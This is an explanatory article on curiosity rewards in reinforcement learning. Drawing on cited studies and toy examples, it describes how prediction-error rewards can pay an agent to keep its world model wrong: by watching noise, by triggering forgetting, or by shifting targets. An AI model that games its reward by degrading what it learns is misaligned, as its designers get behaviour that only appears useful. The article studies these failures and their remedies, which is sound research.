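# Curiosity rewards that pay an agent to keep its world model wrong

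## How a curious agent trains its own world model

A curiosity reward is one that a learning program computes for itself, based on how well or badly it predicts what it will observe next. Researchers use these rewards in reinforcement learning, which trains programs by trial and error, to make a program explore where it has no other guide to what is worth doing. The program makes its predictions with a world model, which it trains on the observations its own actions produce. The actions that earn the reward therefore also supply the data that make the model better or worse. Under some curiosity rewards, a program can earn more by choosing actions that keep the model inaccurate or undo what the model has learned.

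### Reinforcement learning and sparse rewards

In reinforcement learning, the learning program is called an agent, and everything it interacts with is its environment, which may be a game, a simulation or a physical workspace. At each step, the agent chooses an action, the environment moves to a new state, and the agent receives a number called the reward. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions. In the book-length survey *Reinforcement Learning*, Murphy (2024) defines the agent's goal as choosing the policy with the highest expected sum of rewards.

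Most methods count later rewards for less than earlier ones. Yuan (2022), in *Intrinsically-Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, writes the resulting sum, the return, in a form equivalent to

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the next reward, r₂ the one after it, and γ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1. At γ = 0 only the next reward counts. At γ = 0.9 a reward ten steps after r₁ keeps about a third of its value, and at γ = 0.99 about nine tenths. With a discount factor near 1, an action that earns no immediate reward can still be worth taking if it raises later rewards. When the rewards depend on a world model, the agent can raise them by changing what that model learns.

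In current systems the policy is usually a neural network. Training adjusts its weights so that actions followed by a high return become more likely. This works only if the agent receives some reward, and many tasks give almost none until the agent finishes them. *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues, 2017) used a navigation task of this kind, set in nine connected rooms of the video game Doom. The agent received +1 for finding a vest and zero for everything else. From the farthest room, even the best route took about 350 steps. An agent that starts by moving at random will rarely complete such a route, and until it does, training has no rewarded actions to reinforce.

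Researchers responded by adding an intrinsic reward, which the agent computes from its own internal quantities rather than from an outside task score. Pathak and colleagues split the agent into a reward generator and a policy, and trained the policy on the intrinsic reward plus the task reward, which is mostly zero. A year later, *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) compared agents with and without an intrinsic reward in a nine-room maze that paid +1 at the goal. The agent trained on the task reward alone never found the goal, while the agent that also received the intrinsic reward typically ended up reaching it every time.

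Burda and colleagues also trained agents on curiosity alone, with no task reward such as game points, in 54 environments, 48 of them Atari games. Agents using one version of the curiosity reward scored more points than a randomly acting agent in 75% of the Atari games. In Breakout, for example, a ball knocks bricks out of a wall, and each missing brick leaves a more complicated pattern, which is harder to predict and so gives a larger curiosity reward. Losing the last life brings back the full wall, which the model has been trained on many times and predicts well, so the agent learns to stay alive. Whether curiosity leads to a high score depends on the game, and in a few games the curious agent did worse than random play.

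### The world model

A world model is the learned part of an agent that predicts what the agent will observe next, given what it sees and does. Its older use is in planning. Murphy describes model-based reinforcement learning as first learning how the environment responds to actions and then working out a policy from the learned model, for instance by looking ahead through the consequences of possible moves. This can greatly reduce the number of real trials needed, which matters when trials are slow or expensive. The reduction depends on the model's quality. *Curiosity-Critic* (Bhaskara and Wang, 2026) points out that an inaccurate model produces planning errors that compound from one predicted step to the next.

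Intrinsic rewards can help an agent find a distant goal or train an accurate world model. Engineers who only want the agent to reach the goal may accept an inaccurate model as a side effect, as long as the agent gets there. But when the accurate model is the product, as it is for Bhaskara and Wang, a policy that earns reward from the model's mistakes defeats the purpose of training the model.

### Once round the loop

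*Learning to See through Action* (Zarifis, Filntisis et al., 2026) describes DySCOVER, a recent example of a curious agent, which controls simulated robot arms in view of a fixed camera. In outline, such an agent goes through seven steps.

1. The policy takes in the current state and picks an action, such as a movement of the arm.
2. The world model takes the same state and action and predicts the next observation.
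3. The agent carries out the action, and the real observation arrives.
4. The agent compares the prediction with the observation and computes the error.
5. It records a reward for the action, equal to the error or derived from it.
6. A training procedure adjusts the world model's weights so that it would predict that observation better.
7. A second training procedure adjusts the policy's weights so that well-rewarded actions become more likely.

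Real systems group and reorder these steps. Zarifis and colleagues hold all the weights fixed while ten copies of the simulation run for 400 steps each. They then train the policy on those 4,000 steps, and after that train the world model on recordings drawn from a store of up to 200,000 frames. Bhaskara and Wang update their world model after every step. The schedule determines how soon an action can affect a later reward through the model. This takes at least until the next cycle in Zarifis and colleagues' robot system, while in Bhaskara and Wang's system an action may affect the very next prediction.

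Systems also differ in what the model has to predict. A camera image contains thousands of pixels, most of them irrelevant. Pathak and colleagues give the example of leaves moving in a breeze, whose positions are nearly impossible to predict and don't matter to the agent. Their model instead predicts a short numerical summary of the next image. A separate network learns to produce the summary by being trained to identify which action the agent took between two successive images. The leaves don't help with this task, so the summary need not include them. The reward is the squared distance between the predicted and actual summaries, multiplied by a constant.

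The world model and the policy both learn from the model's prediction error. Training pushes the model to lower that error and the policy to find actions that raise it. Burda and colleagues call the resulting dynamics "adversarial and non-stationary". This is usually useful, because the policy steers towards something the model predicts badly, the model trains on it and improves, the reward there shrinks, and the policy moves on.

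In standard supervised learning, a model learns from examples drawn independently from an unknown but fixed process, and its predictions don't affect which examples come next. A curious agent's training data depend on its policy. In the robot system, as Zarifis and colleagues write, the agent's actions determine which observations enter the store, and the models train only on that store. The policy can therefore affect its reward in two ways. It can go where the model's error is already high, as the designers of curiosity rewards intended, or it can influence how high the error will be later by changing what the model trains on.

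The loop can work well in practice. Zarifis and colleagues tested the image-reconstruction part of their system on 3,000 images that the agent had not collected. Compared with rewarding the agent only for images it reconstructed badly, rewarding it only for the world model's prediction error lowered the reconstruction error by 3.7%, and rewarding it for both lowered it by 6.8%. These figures measure how good the collected images were for training a vision model. They are weak evidence of the world model's accuracy, because a policy could gather varied images while keeping that model's error high.

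### Ignorance and randomness

A prediction can fail because the model has not learned something, or because the outcome is random. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, contrast a coin toss with the question of whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone who knows no Swahili may be as unsure about the word as about the coin, but looking in a dictionary would settle only the meaning of the word. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), a textbook, notes that watching a fair coin for longer never helps anyone to predict the next toss, because the chance of heads stays at 50%.

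The noise floor is the part of the prediction error that no amount of data can remove, because the outcome is random. The reducible error is whatever lies above it, which more or better training could remove. (The technical literature speaks of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty.) A single prediction often contains both. Suppose a model gives heads a probability of 0.9 when the coin is in fact fair, and measure its error by surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to what actually happened. Heads then costs it 0.15 bits and tails 3.32 bits, an average of about 1.74 bits per toss. A model that has learned the true odds pays 1 bit per toss for ever. The noise floor is 1 bit, and the remaining 0.74 bits are reducible error. In general, as formulas in Murphy's survey imply,

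expected error = H(p) + KL(p ‖ q)

where p is the true distribution of outcomes and q the model's prediction. H(p) is the entropy of p, a measure of its randomness, and gives the noise floor. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution departs from another, and it falls to zero when the model is right.

A television showing white noise is the familiar example of a reward source that never runs out. No model can learn to predict the next picture, so an agent rewarded for its prediction errors keeps earning reward for as long as it watches. Burda and colleagues put a television with randomly changing channels into their maze and gave the agent an action to change the channel. The television drastically slowed the agent's learning, although in long enough runs the agent sometimes came to reach the goal consistently.

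An agent sees only the total error, and the distinction between its two parts is less clear than in the coin example. Burda and colleagues note that a predictable event can look random if the learning algorithm is weak, the model is too simple or the agent has an incomplete view of the environment. Bhaskara and Wang make the related point that the error of a network of limited size levels off at the lowest value the network and its training method can reach, which may be above the true noise floor.

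Whether an error is reducible also depends on what data the learner can get. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) gives an example in which a hidden fact is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and there are two places to look. Observations at the first place are coin flips unrelated to the fact, while a single observation at the second reveals it. A learner that gets data only from the first place stays just as ignorant of the fact however much it collects. In a curious agent, the policy determines whether the learner ever gets the observation it needs.

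### Three rewards

Researchers have built intrinsic rewards from three main quantities. A world model with weights w has error e(w) on the step just taken, and training on that step changes the weights to w′.

The prediction-error reward, which Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 1991, pays the agent for how wrong the model was about the step just taken:

r = e(w)

The error can be measured as surprisal or as squared distance. Burda and colleagues use squared distance, which they note corresponds to surprisal under a Gaussian prediction with fixed variance.

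Learning progress, also an idea of Schmidhuber's from 1991, pays for the fall in the model's error that training brings about:

r = e(w) − e(w′)

The simplest version, which Bhaskara and Wang give in their account of the earlier work, measures the error on the same step before and after one update.

Information gain pays for how far an observation changes a probabilistic learner's beliefs about how the world works:

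r = KL( p(θ | h, s′) ‖ p(θ | h) )

Here θ is a hypothesis about the environment, h is everything the agent has seen and done so far, and s′ is the new observation. The formula compares the learner's beliefs before and after the observation. In *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?*, Elmoznino, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026) trace the idea to Lindley (1956) and treat it as the ideal against which to judge rewards that are easier to compute.

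The dictionary page and the coin show how the three differ. The amounts below are in bits and assume an ideal learner that at first thinks "head" and "tail" are equally likely and already knows that the coin is fair.

| Event | Prediction error | Learning progress | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the page for the first time | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Reading the page again | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tossing the coin | 1 | 0 | 0 |

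The prediction-error reward does not distinguish the coin from the unread page, but the other two rewards do. Elmoznino and colleagues prove a general form of this. If a learner updates its beliefs exactly as probability theory prescribes, its expected surprisal equals its expected information gain plus the randomness that would remain if it knew the environment completely. All error above that randomness therefore comes from what the learner has yet to discover.

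A neural network trained step by step can be wrong about data it has already seen, because later training has changed the weights that held the answer. It can also see the same data many times and learn little, if training is slow or the examples come in an unhelpful order. Both kinds of error are reducible, and the policy has some influence over whether they persist because it chooses the data. In the noisy-television problem, the agent is rewarded even though its model of the screen is already as good as it can be. If the policy kept reducible error from being corrected, the agent would be rewarded for a model that is worse than it needs to be. For prediction error, learning progress and information gain, the question is whether the agent can get more reward by leaving its model worse.

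## How a prediction-error reward pays for a wrong model

### The 1991 reward

Schmidhuber first set out the prediction-error reward in *A possibility for implementing curiosity and boredom in model-building neural controllers* (1991). He restated in a follow-up paper, *Curious Model-Building Control Systems* (1991), that the agent receives reinforcement for any "mismatch between the expectations of the adaptive world model and reality".

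Schmidhuber intended this to produce a cycle in which the reward fades as the model learns. The agent, which he described as bored at that stage, then turns to parts of the environment that the model still cannot predict, and the cycle starts again.

Schmidhuber left the choice of learning algorithm open, since any sensible reinforcement learning method could turn these rewards into behaviour. Barto (2012), in *Intrinsic Motivation and Reinforcement Learning*, quotes the 1991 paper's remark that curiosity uses the same mechanism as ordinary goal-directed learning, with "no need for devising a separate system". An agent therefore learns to find prediction errors just as it would learn to find points in a game, and it can learn to take several unrewarded steps to reach a large error.

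In the original system, the policy and the model were both recurrent neural networks, which carry information from one step to the next. The model had an extra output that learned to predict the size of the model's error, and the policy learned sequences of actions that increased this output. According to Schmidhuber's *Formal Theory of Creativity, Fun, and Intrinsic Motivation (1990-2010)*, the policy used the world model to search for behaviour with the highest sum of expected future rewards, so the agent was already planning several steps ahead to find errors.

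### One error, two objectives

Schmidhuber later summed up the opposition between the world model (M) and the policy, which he calls the controller (C), as "The loss of M is the gain of C". The line comes from his 2019 review *Generative Adversarial Networks are Special Cases of Artificial Curiosity (1990)*, which compares curious agents with generative adversarial networks, a method for producing realistic images.

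A generative adversarial network (GAN) pairs a generator, which produces images, with a discriminator, which learns to distinguish them from real ones. In Schmidhuber's account, the generator is a curious policy whose only action is to output an image, and the discriminator is a world model that predicts only whether the image belongs to a given set of real images. In a fixed share of trials, a real image replaces the generator's output, so the discriminator sees both kinds. The generator earns reward whenever the discriminator is wrong, so it learns to make images that are harder to tell from real ones.

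Engineers who train a GAN usually want the generator, so it doesn't matter to them if the discriminator ends up guessing, as it does in the ideal case. The same outcome would be a failure when training a world model, because there engineers want the predictor. A GAN's trial is also shorter, with a single output and a single reward. A curious agent may act for thousands of steps, and what its model learns at one step changes the rewards at later ones.

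The intrinsic curiosity module of Pathak and colleagues has the same opposition written into its formulas. Its reward is

r = (η/2) ‖φ̂(s′) − φ(s′)‖²

where φ(s′) is the numerical summary of the next image, φ̂(s′) is the model's prediction of that summary, and η is a positive constant. The world model's training loss, L_F, is half the same squared distance, so the reward is simply η times the loss. Pathak and colleagues write the training of the whole agent as one minimisation:

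minimise −λ E[Σr] + β L_F + (1 − β) L_I

L_I is the loss of the network that identifies which action the agent took, and λ and β set the weight of each part. The prediction error has a minus sign in the first term, because the policy should increase it, and a plus sign in the second, because the model should reduce it.

Predicting a summary instead of pixels keeps the agent from being rewarded for noise such as leaves moving in a breeze. It may not work for noise the agent causes, such as the new picture that appears when it presses a button to change the television channel. The new picture helps to identify the button press, so the summary may include it. The choice of summary also doesn't stop the model from forgetting something it has already learned.

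*Learning to Play With Intrinsically-Motivated, Self-Aware Agents* (Haber, Mrowca and colleagues, 2018) describes an agent that deliberately challenges its world model. The agent moves around a simulated room ten metres square and can push objects in view and within two metres. One version of its world model infers which action led from one set of images to the next. A separate network, the self-model, uses the recent images and a proposed action to predict the world model's errors over several future steps. The policy favours actions with a high total predicted error.

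The world model's training error first fell as it learned how the agent's own movements change the view. It then rose because the agent had begun to seek out objects, whose motion is much harder to predict. In the runs with a single object, interactions with it rose to about 60% of all frames. With two objects in the room, agents whose self-model looked 40 steps ahead later began to bring the objects together, and the error rose again. The longer horizon let the policy find this source of error, which took time to set up. Agents that looked only five steps ahead never brought the objects together.

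The training error rose because the agent was choosing harder data. Training error alone can't distinguish an agent that has found harder problems from one whose model has become worse at the old ones. To measure what the model had learned, Haber and colleagues tested it on separate recordings made under a random policy. It predicted the motion of objects better than models trained in several other ways.

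### Slow learning earns more

Under this reward, the policy's return is the sum of the errors along its path. Suppose the model's error on some event starts at e₀, and each time the agent repeats the event, training multiplies the error by a factor q between 0 and 1. Without discounting, n repetitions earn

e₀ (1 − qⁿ) / (1 − q)

The agent earns more total reward when its model learns more slowly. With e₀ = 1 and n = 20, it earns about 1.1 if each repetition cuts the error to a tenth of its previous value, about 2 if each repetition halves the error, and about 8.8 if each repetition removes only a tenth of it.

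The intended cycle depends on the model improving, but the reward doesn't measure improvement. In *Self-Motivated Development Through Rewards for Predictor Errors / Improvements* (2005), Schmidhuber acknowledged that the original principle had "implicitly and optimistically assumed" that the predictor would improve wherever its error was high. His *Formal Theory* adds that the reward may prevent rather than promote learning progress because of randomness and the predictor's limited computing power. It may also do so because one action can affect the model's errors elsewhere.

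### Three levers

Suppose an agent has 20 pulls to divide among three levers that control a lamp. Its model predicts the lamp's brightness from 0 (off) to 1 (fully on). The reward for each pull is the squared difference between the predicted and actual brightness, and later rewards count as much as earlier ones.

- **Lever A** always turns the lamp on. The model at first predicts 0, so its error is 1, and each pull of A halves that error.
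- **Lever B** turns the lamp on or leaves it off with equal probability. The model already predicts 0.5, which is the best it can do, and its squared error is 0.25 on every pull.
- **Lever C** always leaves the lamp off, as the model predicts, so the error is 0. But the model uses the same weights for C as for A, and training on the dark lamp returns its error on A to 1.

The totals for several ways of using the 20 pulls are as follows.

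| Pulls | Total reward | Error on A afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| A every time | 2 | about 0.000001 |
| B every time | 5 | 1 |
| A twice, then B every time | 6 | 0.25 |
| C, A, C, A and so on | 10 | 0.5 |
| A, A, C over and over, ending with A, A | 10.5 | 0.25 |

The agent that learns A thoroughly earns the least. The agent that alternates C and A earns five times as much, because it collects A's full starting error of 1 on each of ten pulls. It can earn slightly more by pulling A twice before each reset, since the second pull still earns 0.5. No order of pulls earns more than 10.5.

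The reward each agent collects depends on how wrong its model is at the moment of collection, not on how wrong the model is at the end. Pulling B every time leaves the model with no information about A, yet it yields half as much reward as alternating C and A. The behaviour that yields the most reward lets the model learn a little, undoes the learning and then lets it learn again.

The example exaggerates forgetting, since real training would rarely wipe out a skill in one step. It also simplifies lever C by giving it no reward. Gradient descent, the usual training method, changes no weights when the squared error is exactly zero, so a real model would have to be at least slightly wrong about C for training on C to affect A. Pulling C would then give a small reward. Setting that reward to zero makes it clear that C is valuable to the agent only because training on it worsens the model's prediction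 for A.

### Paying for noise and paying for lost learning

Lever B, like the noisy television, rewards the agent for noise. Bhaskara and Wang explain this fault using a more general reward, which is the current error minus the error that would remain once the model had finished learning. The 1991 reward is the special case that sets the remaining error to zero, which is correct only in a completely deterministic environment, where the same action in the same situation always has the same result. In their test, which mixed predictable and random observations, agents trained on the raw error learned worse models than agents that moved at random.

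The agent gains reward by alternating C and A because one action undoes what the model learned from the other. Randomness isn't the cause, since both levers are fully predictable and all the error on A is reducible. Bhaskara and Wang describe a similar problem when they point out that the 1991 reward depends only on the current step. It therefore gives the agent no reason to choose data that would keep the model accurate on earlier steps, and that accuracy may decline. With lever C, the decline also raises the agent's later reward.

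Removing lever B, or giving the agent a model that never forgets, separates the two faults. The table shows for each case the most reward the agent can earn in 20 pulls.

| | Model forgets A after C | Model never forgets |
|---|---|---|
| With lever B | 10.5 | 6 |
| Without lever B | 10.5 | 2 |

If the model forgets, removing the random lever doesn't change the best total, so the agent would still earn reward by undoing what its model has learned, even in a world without randomness. If the model never forgets, lever C is useless, but the agent still does best by leaving A half-learned and pulling B for the remaining 18 turns.

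The two faults also differ in when they produce reward. Lever B gives its reward immediately, so it attracts even an agent that considers only the next reward. Such an agent would pull A two or three times, until A gave no more reward than B, and then settle on B. Lever C gives no reward when pulled and only increases the reward for the next pull of A, so only an agent that considers later rewards would pull it.

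Schmidhuber notes in *Formal Theory* that curiosity rewards eventually fall once the model has learned a regularity, and that a good learning algorithm must detect and predict this fall. An algorithm that can predict when a reward will fade may also be able to predict what would bring it back.

### When the reward does fade

Without lever B or forgetting, the reward works as Schmidhuber intended. The agent can earn no more than 2 in total from lever A, however it spaces its pulls, and can earn more only by finding something else that the model has not learned. If there were ten levers like A, each with its own lamp, the reward would favour exploration, because 20 pulls of one lever would earn 2, while two pulls of each would earn 15. In his 2019 review, Schmidhuber still calls this approach "a fine exploration strategy in many deterministic environments". A GAN is also deterministic in this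 sense, since a given image either belongs to the set of real images or does not.

The robot simulation by Zarifis and colleagues, which has no built-in source of noise such as a television, gives some support to this defence. An agent rewarded only for its world model's raw prediction error collected better images than one that moved at random, and a vision model trained on its images had about 24% less reconstruction error. Adding prediction error to another reward also helped. An agent rewarded only for images it reconstructed badly took 10 million steps to reach a certain accuracy, but about 5 million when the raw prediction error was added.

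Even there, Zarifis and colleagues found that the reward distorted the agent's behaviour by encouraging large, jerky arm movements. A large movement changes the image a lot, which tends to produce a large prediction error, whether or not the model learns much from it. This distortion requires only that some actions produce bigger errors than others for reasons unrelated to what the model can learn from them, so it can occur without randomness or forgetting.

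A deterministic world may still be unpredictable for a particular model. Schmidhuber's example is the decimal expansion of π. A short program can compute the digits exactly, but a simple statistical learner that sees only a limited run of earlier digits will guess the next one no better than chance. If a lever displayed the digits of π in order, the agent would earn reward from it indefinitely, as it does from lever B.

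What the model has to predict also matters. Haber and colleagues describe an agent that presses an object straight down into the floor. The object stays still however hard the agent presses, so a model that has to infer the force from the images cannot succeed, even though the physics is deterministic.

The other condition is that the model keeps what it has learned. The prediction-error reward does nothing to ensure this, which depends on how engineers train the model. Zarifis and colleagues' main system stores 200,000 frames, so the model continues to train on old observations after the agent has moved on. Haber and colleagues ran 16 copies of their simulation, each with a store of only 250 steps. Once an observation had dropped out of that store, the model could train on something similar only if the policy led the agent back to it.

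## Ways a policy can keep the predictor inaccurate

A policy that chooses the predictor's training data has some influence over most causes of prediction error. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards et al., 2018) lists four such causes. The predictor may have seen too few similar examples, the outcome may be random, the predictor may lack the information or capacity to represent the answer, or training may have failed to find the best available weights. Only error from the first cause is useful as a curiosity reward, because the agent can reduce it by exploring. But in practice all four contribute to the error, and the agent earns the same reward whichever is responsible.

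### Random outcomes

The simplest way for a policy to keep the predictor inaccurate is to stay near something random, such as the television that Burda and colleagues put in their maze. The television slowed the agent with both kinds of image summary they tested, one from a network trained to identify the agent's actions, as Pathak and colleagues proposed, and one from a network with fixed random weights. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) cites the result as evidence that summaries trained on actions don't protect an agent that holds the "remote control". The experiment demonstrates distraction, but it measured how soon the agent learned to reach the goal, not how accurate its world model was.

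Burda and colleagues had added the television because they saw no such effect in their games. The effect did appear in the random network distillation experiments, in Montezuma's Revenge, a game whose first level has 24 rooms. The researchers had set the game to repeat the agent's previous action at random a quarter of the time, so that the agent could not memorise a sequence of moves. An agent with a prediction-error reward kept moving back and forth between two rooms. Near the boundary, its model could not predict whether one more step would take the agent across, and therefore which room would appear next.

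That agent's final score averaged 400, compared with 2,497 for an agent trained on game points alone, so this curiosity reward made the agent worse at the game. Burda and colleagues saw similar behaviour in two other games, Private Eye and Pitfall!. This is better evidence than the television because the researchers had added the randomness for another purpose and the agent found a way to exploit it.

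### Lawful outcomes that the predictor does not learn

An outcome may follow a rule that the predictor is too simple to represent. In their large-scale study, Burda and colleagues found that agents rewarded for errors in predicting raw pixels did badly in every environment where they compared different kinds of prediction. They suggest that pixels are hard to predict well and that small, irrelevant details may account for most of the error.

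Movements of the agent's own body may have a similar effect. SensorimotorAI's *Intrinsic Goals for Autonomous Agents* (2026), a report on a talk by the researcher Reece Keller, describes a simulated swimmer, rewarded for prediction error, that twitches its joints in place and never approaches a nearby ball. According to the report, the errors from twitching are enough to saturate the world model's learning. This account of one video is weak evidence about whether the model could have learned to predict the twitches.

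Random network distillation (RND) avoids both noise and limited capacity by giving the predictor a different task. The predictor learns to reproduce the output of a target network with fixed random weights, given the same observation, and the reward is the squared difference between their outputs. A given observation always produces the same target output, so there is no noise floor. Designers can also choose a target that the predictor is able to match.

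The remaining error should then reflect how familiar an observation is. Burda and colleagues checked this by training predictors on images of handwritten zeros mixed with varying numbers of another digit. Predictors trained on more examples of the other digit had smaller errors on new images of it. In Montezuma's Revenge, agents that received only the RND reward consistently found more than half of the 24 rooms. RND does not learn what actions do, so engineers who want a world model for planning still have to train one separately.

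Even with a fixed target, an agent can keep finding observations that the predictor has not learned. *BAMDP Shaping* (2024) gives the example of a television that shows an infinite series of new images. The predictor could learn any one of them, but the agent never has to see the same image twice, so an RND agent could stay in front of the screen forever.

Burda and colleagues noticed that their RND agent, once it had collected all the points it could reliably get, often began playing with dangerous objects. In Montezuma's Revenge it jumped back and forth over a moving skull, moved in between laser gates, and stepped on and off disappearing bridges. They suggest that such situations are hard to reach and therefore rare in the agent's past experience. If so, the agent was earning reward from things its predictor could have learned but had seldom seen. Tracking the predictor's error as the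 agent repeated the jump would directly test this explanation.

An agent can keep earning reward by visiting places rarely if the predictor loses some of its learning between visits. Suppose the error at each place starts at 1, each visit halves it, and each step erases 1% of what the predictor has learned about that place. An agent that cycles through ten places eventually finds an error of about 0.17 at each stop. With a hundred places, the error is about 0.78, so the agent earns more than four times as much reward per step for as long as it continues. A few visits in a row would remove almost all the error at any one place, but the long tour never includes them, and to an observer it would look like thorough exploration.

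### Overwriting earlier learning

Training a neural network on one situation may make its predictions about others worse, because the same weights produce all of its predictions. Researchers call severe cases of this catastrophic forgetting, or catastrophic interference.

Training a predictor on one situation can make it less accurate in another, even if it has only two weights. Consider a model that predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, where x₁ and x₂ describe the situation. In situation A both are 1, and the correct answer is 1. In situation C, x₁ is 1 and x₂ is 0, and the correct answer is 0. If both weights start at zero, training on A raises each to 0.5, which gives the correct answer for A but 0.5 for C. Training on C then returns w₁ to 0, which lowers the prediction for A from 1 to 0.5.

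Weights of 0 and 1 would fit both situations, and the model approaches them if the agent keeps alternating. If each visit trains the model until it predicts the current situation correctly, the squared errors are 1, 0.25, 0.25, 0.0625, 0.0625 and so on. The agent's total reward is then about 1.67, compared with 1 for visiting only A. Forgetting therefore gives the agent only a limited amount of extra reward, because alternating also trains the model to fit both situations. The three-lever example assumes a conflict that training never resolves. A model with a single weight for both situations would have such a conflict, since any value that is right for one is wrong for the other.

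The order of the training data matters because a predictor that trains only on what the agent has just seen may get thousands of updates from one region while nothing corrects the damage to its predictions elsewhere. The original RND method trains its predictor this way, on the latest batch of experience. According to *Amplifying the Imitation Effect for Reinforcement Learning of UCAV's Mission Execution* (2019), the predictor then learns mainly about recently visited states and its error on earlier ones may rise, so the agent may treat familiar places as new. The paper proposes a replay memory, which stores old examples so that the predictor can keep training on them.

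Hwang, Hong and colleagues (2023), in *Neuro-Inspired Fragmentation and Recall to Overcome Catastrophic Forgetting in Curiosity*, measured how an RND predictor forgets. An agent moved at random for a million steps on a 10 by 10 grid, where each square had its own random pattern of 32 numbers. The agent could not walk back into its starting square. When the researchers returned it there every 200 steps, the predictor's error on that square kept falling. When they never returned it, or made each episode ten steps longer than the last, the error rose. Because the policy was random and never trained, the order of the observations was enough to cause the forgetting.

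The same thing happened in the Atari game James Bond. Every episode opens with the same image, yet the RND reward for that image kept rising during training. Hwang and colleagues explain that an agent survives longer as it improves, so the predictor is updated more on later scenes before the opening appears again. They also tested predictors from three stages of training on the same recorded episode. At moments when the agent was about to die, the reward fell between 20 and 60 million frames, then rose again by 100 million. Training a policy on that reward would again have encouraged it to seek out those moments.

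To estimate how much forgetting harms exploration, Hwang and colleagues used a simpler reward, 1/√N, where N is the number of times the agent has seen an observation, and made the counts decay. In a maze of six rooms, an agent with permanent counts reached a task reward of 0.6 within 10 million steps, while an agent whose counts shrank by 0.1% at every update earned almost nothing. At that rate, a count halves in about 700 updates. The result shows that exploration can fail when familiar places become rewarding again, but a network may forget more slowly or less evenly than the counts decayed in this test.

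Interference also affects agents that have a replay memory. In *On Catastrophic Interference in Atari 2600 Games*, Fedus, Ghosh and colleagues (2020) studied the networks that game-playing agents use to predict their future score. They divided each game into segments, trained a network on one segment and tracked its errors on the others. In Pong, training on one segment generally reduced the errors on all segments. In Montezuma's Revenge, training on any of the first five segments increased the errors on the other four. In Breakout, training on later segments did more damage to predictions on earlier ones than the reverse.

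Fedus and colleagues then copied agents that had stopped improving and started each copy from the best position the original had reached. The copy trained only on what came next, so its updates could not worsen the play that led there. In Montezuma's Revenge, the original was stuck at about 6,600 points, while copies reached as many as 14,500. Across the Atari games, the median gain was 25%, compared with about 3% from training the original for twice as long. The researchers conclude that replay alone did not prevent forgetting, possibly because the agent's learning also changes the data it collects. The results show how readily a network forgets, but not whether a policy would exploit that forgetting, because these agents were not rewarded for prediction errors.

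*Curious Replay for Model-based Adaptation* (2023) reports a more favourable result for replay, this time in a world model. The researchers placed an object in an agent's environment for a million steps and then removed it. With a large store of past experience, the world model showed no sign of forgetting the object. When they emptied the store at the same time as removing the object, the model's error rose dramatically.

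Hwang and colleagues used several predictors instead of one. Their program sets the current predictor aside when its error jumps, starts a new one, and brings the old one back when the agent meets a similar observation. With this method, the reward for the opening image of James Bond stayed almost level after a short initial rise, and the average score went from 2,946 to 13,073. The method beat RND in eight of the 16 games tested. It did worse in Montezuma's Revenge, perhaps because the agent saw too little variety for dividing observations among predictors to be useful.

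### Changing what the predictor has to predict

If a system trains its image-summary network on the agent's own data, every update to that network changes the correct answers for the predictor. A predictor that predicted the old summaries accurately would be wrong about the new ones, even if it had forgotten nothing and the environment had not changed. The error also depends on scale, since doubling every number in both the summary and the prediction quadruples the squared error. In principle, a policy could earn reward by collecting images that keep the summary network changing.

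In their large-scale study, Burda and colleagues list stability as one quality of a good summary. Raw pixels and the output of a fixed random network are stable, while summaries trained to identify actions are not. This instability did not seem to hurt performance much. Agents outscored random play in 75% of the Atari games with summaries trained to identify actions, and in 70% with fixed random summaries. The two kinds of summary also contain different information, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of a changing target. There is less evidence for this route than for noise or forgetting.

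RND rules this out entirely because its target network never changes. The robot system of Zarifis and colleagues uses a learned summary of each image but limits the problem in two ways. Its image encoder learns only from reconstructing images, so the world model's training error does not alter it. After each encoder update, the program also recomputes the summaries of stored images before training the world model on them. The world model therefore adapts to the new summaries, as far as one round of training allows, before the agent collects its next batch of experience.

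### Designers who slow or reset the predictor

In RND, Burda and colleagues deliberately kept the predictor from learning too quickly. They wanted to run more copies of the game in parallel so that the policy could adapt faster to rewards that soon disappear. But more copies also produce more data for the predictor, which would make the rewards disappear sooner. They therefore discarded part of the predictor's data at random, while the policy still trained on everything. The predictor trained on a quarter of the experience with 128 copies and on a thirty-second with 1,024, which in both cases is as much as 32 copies would have supplied.

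The reward therefore fades more slowly than it would if the predictor trained on all the available data. This does little harm in RND, where the predictor exists only to produce the reward. Doing the same to a world model would make the model less accurate in order to keep rewarding the policy.

*What You Think is What You See* (2026) describes GLANCE, a system that erases part of what its predictor has learned. It trains an agent built on a vision-language model, a network that processes both images and text, and adds a prediction-error reward to the task reward. When the prediction error has almost stopped changing for a set number of steps, GLANCE resets a small network involved in the prediction to random weights. The error jumps, and the agent returns to familiar situations. GLANCE keeps the trained image encoder so that the agent can relearn those situations in finer visual detail.

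GLANCE's program resets the network, so GLANCE is not an example of a policy that has learned to damage its predictor. But the policy may influence when the reset happens, because the trigger depends on data the policy collects. An agent that stayed where its predictor had nothing more to learn could trigger the next reset sooner and then earn reward from the renewed errors. Designers could prevent this by resetting the network on a fixed schedule.

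### Safeguards in recent systems

Researchers were still using raw prediction error as a reward in 2026, in GLANCE and in one version of the robot system by Zarifis and colleagues. In another test, Zarifis and colleagues used a reward that corrects for the expected error and cut the system's store of past images to 16,000 frames, less than a tenth of the usual size. The vision model still had 15.3% less reconstruction error than one trained on images from an agent rewarded only for poor reconstruction. The smaller store evidently did not ruin the vision model, but we can infer little from this about how much the world model forgot.

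Fernando, Banarse and Osindero (2025), in *Wanting to be Understood*, use a reward that depends on the predictor's confidence. Their agents move around a circle, and each has a predictor that estimates whether it will cross another agent or an object at the next step. If the predictor has confidence p, the agent receives

r = 1 − p when the prediction is right, and r = pⁿ when it is wrong

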